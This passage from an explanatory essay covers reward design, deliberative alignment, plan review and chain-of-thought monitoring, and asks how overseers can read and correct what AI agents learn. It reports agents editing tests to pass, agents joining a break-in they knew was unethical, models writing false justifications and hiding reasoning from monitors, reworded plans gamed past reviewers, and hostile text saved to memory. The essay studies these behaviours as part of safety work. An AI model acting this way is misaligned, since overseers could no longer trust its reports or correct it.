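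Suppose a programming agent edits the tests instead of fixing the program. If the reward depends only on the outcome, the edit earns 1. If the reward depends only on an overseer's judgment of the edit, the edit earns a low mark even if the agent later succeeds. Combining the two may not be enough to discourage the edit. If the overseer subtracts 0.3 for the edit but success still earns 1, the agent receives a net reward of 0.7 and will learn to edit the tests.

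An agent rewarded for each step an overseer approves can't learn from success that a step was better than it looked. Silver and Sutton's cake expert is this kind of overseer, with the limits they described. To reward AlphaGo's move 37, an overseer would have had to recognise it as good before seeing how the game went. AlphaGo's designers could let it find such moves from outcomes alone because the rules of Go define winning exactly.

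*Proof-of-Use* (2025) notes that rewards for each step may be harder to game. But a model can still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as DeepSeek found, or to hide what it is doing. Hiding is a particular danger when the judged steps are the model's own reasoning.

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI announced in December 2024, changes what the model reasons about. Training starts with a model that is already helpful and can reason at length, then has two stages:

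1. The model answers requests with the relevant safety rules in its context, so that its reasoning refers to them. The developers remove the rules from the context and train the model to reproduce the reasoning and answers. It has to learn what the rules contain.
2. RL then rewards answers that a second model, which can read the rules, judges to comply with them.

The method combines the approaches compared so far. In the first stage, the model learns from a version of itself that has more information, much as in SDPO. In the second, it is trained by RL with a model as judge. This method has a clear advantage over training that only marks answers as acceptable or not. For example, when a user disguised a forbidden request as a cipher, OpenAI's o1 decoded the message in its chain of thought, recalled the rule and refused. A model that answers at once might have missed the disguised request.

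However, refusing a harmful request is much easier than keeping to the developers' aims through days of independent work. The judge in the second stage can also be wrong, and then the model may learn to write reasoning that sounds as if it follows the rules. Jose and Stastny's experiment with synthetic documents shows that a model can endorse a principle in every test and still generalise in a way its developers did not intend.

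### When an agent reviews its own plans

A model that can reason about written rules could also check its plans against them while it works. This is the idea behind System 2 alignment, which would keep agents to their goals using the same deliberate reasoning that makes them capable. Before an important action, the agent would consider the likely consequences, whether the action conflicts with its instructions, and whether it needs a person's permission. It would check new subgoals the same way. A subgoal of hiding something from people, for example, should fail the check even if it would help with the main task.

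Developers have commercial reasons to build such reviews, because an agent that spends a customer's money on a bad plan is of little use. They could train the model to carry them out, as in deliberative alignment, or write software that requires a review before certain actions. A separate copy of the model that hasn't read the reasoning behind the plan would be the best reviewer, because an agent that has just decided to do something will usually say yes when it asks itself whether it really wants to do it.

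OpenAI's report provides some evidence for outside review. The company tested its "auto-review" system, in which another model examines actions that need special permission, on attempts from the Hugging Face incident. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each attempt. OpenAI also found that the agents' tendency to break into other systems during the benchmark could fall more than 100-fold when they used the instructions and software of its public products. These are OpenAI's own preliminary tests, done after it knew what to look for. But they suggest that much of the behaviour depended on context, and that reviewing actions can help even if training has already rewarded the wrong ones.

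The main objection to relying on reflection is that it can change what a goal means to an agent. An agent told to avoid harming any person has to decide what counts as a person and as harm. If it revises either definition, it may behave very differently while still believing that it is following the original instruction. People also revise such definitions, for better and for worse, and careful thought has led many of them to extend moral concern to more beings. A developer can't assume that people would accept an AI agent's conclusions, or that the agent would let anyone reverse them.

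The Hugging Face agents showed a simpler version of the problem. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. The agents joined anyway because they thought helping the group's research into cheating would be broadly useful, which they judged more important than the rule, and because they were inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours, more than 90% quickly took part.

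A separate reviewer makes this kind of reasoning less likely to succeed, but the agent must not be allowed to keep resubmitting a rejected plan. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves a bad plan 1% of the time. If the agent can reword the plan and submit it 50 times, and each review is independent, the chance that at least one version is approved is about 40%. The agent would then be searching for the reviewer's mistakes, much as RL searches for mistakes in a reward. A refusal therefore has to apply to the plan however the agent rewords it, and a person should review repeated attempts.

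## Whether people can read and correct what an agent has learned

A reviewer can reject a bad plan without knowing why the agent proposed it. To stop the agent from proposing similar plans later, someone has to find out what it learned and change that. How hard this is depends on where the agent stores what it learned.

### One false lesson in three places

Suppose a programming agent runs a company's billing tests during a network outage. The tests fail although the code is fine, and the agent concludes that billing tests are unreliable and not worth running.

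If the agent writes this in its notes, an engineer can read the line, recognise the mistake and delete it, so the bad advice will no longer be in the agent's context for the next task. If she later finds that the tests really are unreliable, she can put the line back.

The conclusion may instead appear only in the chain of thought, as "billing tests are flaky, skip them". A monitor, usually a second model that reads the agent's reasoning and actions, can then stop the agent before it releases untested code. But blocking one attempt doesn't correct the agent, because the conclusion came from its notes or its weights and will probably recur.

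RL can also put the habit into the weights without anyone stating it. If attempts that skip the slow tests finish in time more often, they earn more reward, and each update makes skipping more likely. The habit is then stored in billions of numbers that also hold everything else the model knows, so the engineer has no line to delete. Researchers have tools for examining a model's internal workings, but these need further breakthroughs before anyone can rely on them to oversee agents, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere.

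| | What an overseer can inspect | What she can edit | How she can undo the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Written memory** | Every note, though not how the model will interpret it | Any line | Delete the line or restore an earlier version |
| **Chain of thought** | What the model wrote this time, which may omit things that influenced it | The current attempt only | She can't, because the cause lies in the notes or weights |
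| **Weights** | Mostly the behaviour they produce | The whole model, by further training that may change other behaviour too | Return to weights saved earlier and lose everything learned since |

### Why a reward for right answers doesn't keep reasoning readable

DeepSeek's R1-Zero switched between languages in the middle of its solutions, and training didn't stop it because the reward covered only the final answer and the format. A correct solution in a mixture of English and Chinese received the same reward as one in plain English. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, so that GRPO gives each success an advantage of +0.5 and each failure −0.5. If two successes and two failures mix languages, their advantages cancel, and mixing becomes neither more nor less likely. If three successes and one failure mix languages, perhaps only by luck, their advantages sum to 1.5 − 0.5 = +1, and the model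 mixes languages more.

The reasoning stays close to ordinary language mainly because pretraining gives the model a strong tendency to write as people do before RL starts. DeepSeek's penalty for drifting from a reference copy also helped, but each time DeepSeek replaced the copy, the penalty stopped counting the drift that had already happened. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered accuracy.

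Readable reasoning can still be incomplete. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) therefore measure both legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). A language consistency reward improves only legibility.

The lack of pressure also has an advantage, which is central to Korbak and colleagues' case. Developers train a model's answers to look helpful and harmless, so an answer reveals little about bad intentions. When RL rewards only the outcome, nobody trains the reasoning to look good, so the model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of it. In March 2025, OpenAI described a monitor that used this by reading an agent's reasoning. The agent had to make all the tests pass in partly finished software, and the monitor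 was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. During training, the agent discovered two reward hacks that worked in nearly all the environments.

### Keeping the reasoning away from the grader

Penalising a model whenever its reasoning contains a plan to cheat can teach it to cheat without writing down the plan. Suppose a grader takes marks off the billing agent for writing "skip the tests". The agent can avoid the penalty by running the tests or by skipping them without saying so, and skipping them is faster. Korbak and colleagues warn that this kind of training may make the reasoning a less faithful account of how the model reaches its decisions.

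To keep the chain of thought useful as evidence, developers often hide it from the automated grader during RL, so that the grader scores only the answer and actions. In the RL stage of deliberative alignment, for instance, OpenAI's grader scores only the final response. The earlier stage, however, trains the model directly on reasoning that refers to the rules, so the separation isn't complete.

Training can also affect an agent's reasoning indirectly. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to please people may also change the reasoning. If human raters see the reasoning, it may sway their ratings, and a reward model will learn those preferences. Over many runs, even using a monitor to find and fix flaws in training tasks favours whatever the monitor misses.

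Keeping the grader from seeing the reasoning also takes careful engineering. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for mistakenly exposing the reasoning to training pressure more than once. Redwood adds that protecting the reasoning was not a top priority at Anthropic, because its case for safety relied little on being able to read it.

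Some researchers may accept slightly less readable reasoning in exchange for better alignment. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that supervising the reasoning could make models substantially better aligned, and they don't want developers to rule it out. They recommend measuring how this supervision affects monitorability and weighing any loss against any gain in alignment.

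### When a model has to write its reasoning down

A transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, passes information through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. Within one pass, information only moves up the stack. To build on a result from a high layer, the model has to write it as a token and read it back in at the bottom. If a model had 100 layers and each could do one step of reasoning, a problem with 1,000 steps, each depending on the last, would need at least ten passes, with some intermediate result written down between them.

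Korbak and colleagues conclude that on sufficiently hard tasks, current models must use their written reasoning as working memory, and that people can understand this reasoning by default. They expect many of the most severe risks to involve such tasks, because planning a long deception takes a lot of thought. On easier tasks, a model may write down its reasoning out of habit, but an overseer can't rely on it to do so.

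The billing agent's false lesson is a hard case for this argument because skipping a test takes almost no thought. Once the habit is in the weights, the agent could skip tests without any sign of it in the text.

Models leave out some influences on their answers when they explain their reasoning. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers put hints in test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the researchers rewarded the models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications. Exame also reports an objection by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed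 to mention the hint counted as faithful by other measures.

### From reassuring results to a decline

Measurements of how well models' reasoning can be monitored looked good until early 2026. In October 2025, Emmons and colleagues had another model rate the reasoning of several leading models on difficult benchmarks, and found high monitorability. They cautioned that the ratings described ordinary behaviour and gave little evidence about a model that was trying to be evasive. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* was also encouraging, because models that can't shape their reasoning even when asked are less likely to be able to disguise it.

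GPT-6 Astra overtook that result within six months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that gave models ordinary benchmark questions along with an instruction about their reasoning, such as to write it only in lowercase letters. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so researchers compared passages of similar length. In passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

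Astra's control over its reasoning grew markedly during RL training, which had not happened with earlier models. OpenAI is fairly confident that significant grading of the reasoning did not cause this, but has not found the cause. If OpenAI is right, hiding a model's reasoning from graders is not enough to keep the model from learning to control it.

Control over style is only indirect evidence about oversight, so OpenAI also tested monitors directly. In some tests, researchers added a hint and asked the monitor whether it had changed the agent's answer. In others, the monitor had to identify the steps an agent took, or predict from its reasoning whether its code cheated. The score combines how often the monitor catches what it should and how often it correctly finds nothing. In its basic form,

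$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

A monitor that catches 80% of cases and correctly clears 90% of the rest scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it never clears a case correctly.

Monitors generally did better when the agent wrote out more of its reasoning. Astra's reasoning was less revealing than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, but the gap narrowed as the reasoning grew longer. Most of the decline came from short or empty reasoning that left out the evidence a monitor needed. On some tests, the gap remained however long the reasoning was. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

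A monitor that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. But a monitor that saw both reasoning and actions generally did worse with Astra.

Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI had earlier found a smaller model with long reasoning could sometimes match a stronger one that wrote little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computation, so a company answering millions of requests has a reason to prefer the stronger one. Penalties on reasoning length, like the one Meta used for Muse Spark, also encourage shorter reasoning. SDPO shortened answers too, so a more deliberate way of learning may leave an overseer with less to read.

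RL is only part of the cause of the decline in monitorability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, reports that better base models and some architecture changes let models solve more without writing anything, while RL and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, and Inc. Russia notes that in separate tests, models with more control were not more successful at avoiding monitors. OpenAI still expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. An agent that learned deliberately from a strong base model would also be able to do more without writing out its reasoning, so critics of RL can't blame the decline on rewards alone.

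Astra's release also started a separate argument about its architecture, a looped transformer. This design sends information through the same layers several times before writing a token, so the model can do more steps in one pass. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the architecture does not explain the rise in Astra's control over its reasoning.

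### One layer among several

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra in September, acknowledges that the model's monitorability has decreased. Astra could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to. OpenAI relies mainly on the model being well aligned, and treats monitoring as an additional layer that also reveals where alignment needs work. It monitors all of Astra's tool use, inside and outside the company, and concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. In the full system card, OpenAI says it won't accept a decline in monitorability beyond some limit, which it doesn't specify, without new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations.

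The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view from its own tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

Showing a monitor an agent's reasoning doesn't always help it catch violations. Exame describes an AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI has not said how many records this covered or why the monitor got worse. A plausible explanation in the reasoning may have led it to classify a suspicious action as innocent, and models from the same family may tend to miss the same violations. The simulation's result conflicts with OpenAI's own tests, where monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially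 better than those that saw only actions. Developers therefore need to test whether the reasoning helps a particular monitor before they rely on that monitor.

### The case for written memory

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini made an influential case for keeping an agent's goals in text. Their language agents consist of a language model and a surrounding program that stores beliefs, goals and plans as sentences and gives the model the relevant ones when the agent has to decide what to do. They argue that these sentences are the agent's beliefs and goals because of the part they play in its decisions. An overseer can read them to learn what the agent is trying to do, whereas if the agent were trained purely by RL, she would have to infer its goals from its behaviour. A designer can also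 state a goal in ordinary language instead of writing a reward function that the agent might satisfy in an unintended way.

The forum post *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* makes a similar distinction, expressing less concern about systems that call a language model many times than about underlying models that RL has made more capable.

Most capable agents now belong to both categories, because the program around the model stores text and the model itself was trained with a lot of RL. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument still applies to the stored text, but the weights determine how the model interprets it. An agent with the stored goal "keep the billing system reliable" might run more tests or hide failures, depending on what training has taught it about reliability.

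### Whether the notes drive the behaviour

Vassilyev and colleagues assume that changing the context reliably changes what an agent does, since developers train current models to follow instructions. An engineer can test this for any note by running the same tasks with and without it. Suppose the agent skips the billing tests in 40 out of 50 runs with the note and in 3 out of 50 without it. Then the note is responsible, and deleting it will mostly solve the problem. If the agent still skips the tests in 38 runs without the note, the habit is in the weights or in another note, and the note being tested only describes it.

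Biddulph and Carroll generally reduced cheating by deleting text from GEPA's prompts, which is good evidence that people can correct an agent by editing its prompt. But the remaining wording sometimes still encouraged cheating, so checking the agent's behaviour after an edit is as important as reading the edited prompt.

Text has less influence when it contradicts what the weights have learned. Yudelson and Ivanov's instruction never to cheat soon stopped working while training kept rewarding cheating. In the Hugging Face incident, agents recognised that the attack broke the rules and joined it anyway. An overseer who read only their instructions would not have expected this. Written goals are therefore better evidence of how an agent will behave when its model has a record of following instructions than when RL has taught it to work around them.

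### Thousands of lessons

An agent that works all day can write lessons faster than people can check them. At two minutes per lesson, a reviewer would need 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work, to check 5,000 lessons. Checking each lesson by itself could also miss problems caused by combining two sensible lessons, such as "release urgent fixes immediately" and "treat payment problems as urgent". The 5,000 lessons form about 12.5 million pairs to check.

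Spot checks catch common faults but miss rare ones. If 50 of the 5,000 lessons are false, a random sample of 200 will contain two of them on average, but it has only a 4% chance of including the note about billing tests. A second model could read every lesson, but it may repeat the agent's mistakes. People would do better to review notes according to what they could affect, starting with those about permissions, money, safety checks and the agent's own goals.

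A structured playbook with a version history makes it easier for people to read and correct what an agent has learned. A reviewer can see what changed yesterday without rereading everything, and can restore one entry without changing the others.

Deleting a false lesson may not remove the conclusions the agent drew from it. The agent may note that the billing tests are unreliable and later add a second note that billing releases needn't wait for test results. If the engineer deletes only the first note, the second still affects every billing release. To undo the mistake completely, she needs a record of which earlier notes the agent relied on when it wrote each new one.

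Hostile text can persist in the same way. An agent that reads web pages, emails or shared files may save an outsider's false claim or instruction as if it had learned the lesson itself, then apply it to unrelated tasks long after the original source is gone. If several agents share a memory, the error reaches all of them. A memory system therefore needs to record where each entry came from and restrict what can be saved.

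### When the text becomes only a record

In Elicit's essay, Stuhlmüller expects that once deliberate updates work, developers will want to speed them up by distillation. He considers this much safer than learning only by fast, fixed updates.

But deleting a note no longer corrects the agent once its lesson has been distilled into the weights. Suppose developers collect attempts that the agent made with the billing note in its context, then train the model to behave the same way without the note. The agent will then skip the tests even if the note is deleted. The model also relies less on writing out a reason for skipping them, so its chain of thought may stop mentioning the lesson. SDPO and ROFT put lessons into the weights from the start, so deleting the feedback or explanation afterwards doesn't undo the training.

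The surviving text is still useful. When RL alone produces a habit, no document describes it, so an engineer may not know what to look for. An archive of distilled lessons lists behaviours to test and the date each entered the weights. The list is incomplete because training on a text can also teach things the text doesn't contain. For example, training on Jose and Stastny's documents in favour of reward hacking left their model more misaligned after RL, although the model defended the documents' claims.

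A false lesson is hard to remove from a model's weights, even with a complete archive of the lessons. Suppose developers train 500 lessons into the weights every month and discover after six months that one from the first batch was false. The cleanest remedy is to restore the weights from before the first round and repeat all six rounds with the other 2,999 lessons. Training the model against the false lesson takes less work, but research on conditional misalignment suggests the model may still act on it in situations the new training didn't cover.

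Low-rank adapters offer a partial solution, because removing an adapter restores the original weights exactly. A developer could keep each batch of lessons in its own adapter and remove a faulty batch, though this would also remove the good lessons in it. Removal works less cleanly if later batches were trained with the faulty one in place, since they may depend on it.

Developers can also delay distillation, as Karpathy's system prompt learning allows, so that people can first see how a lesson works on real tasks. A few weeks of ordinary billing runs would probably expose the false note while an engineer could still correct it by deleting one line. Lessons about rare emergencies might go untested for years, so developers have the most reason to keep those in writing.
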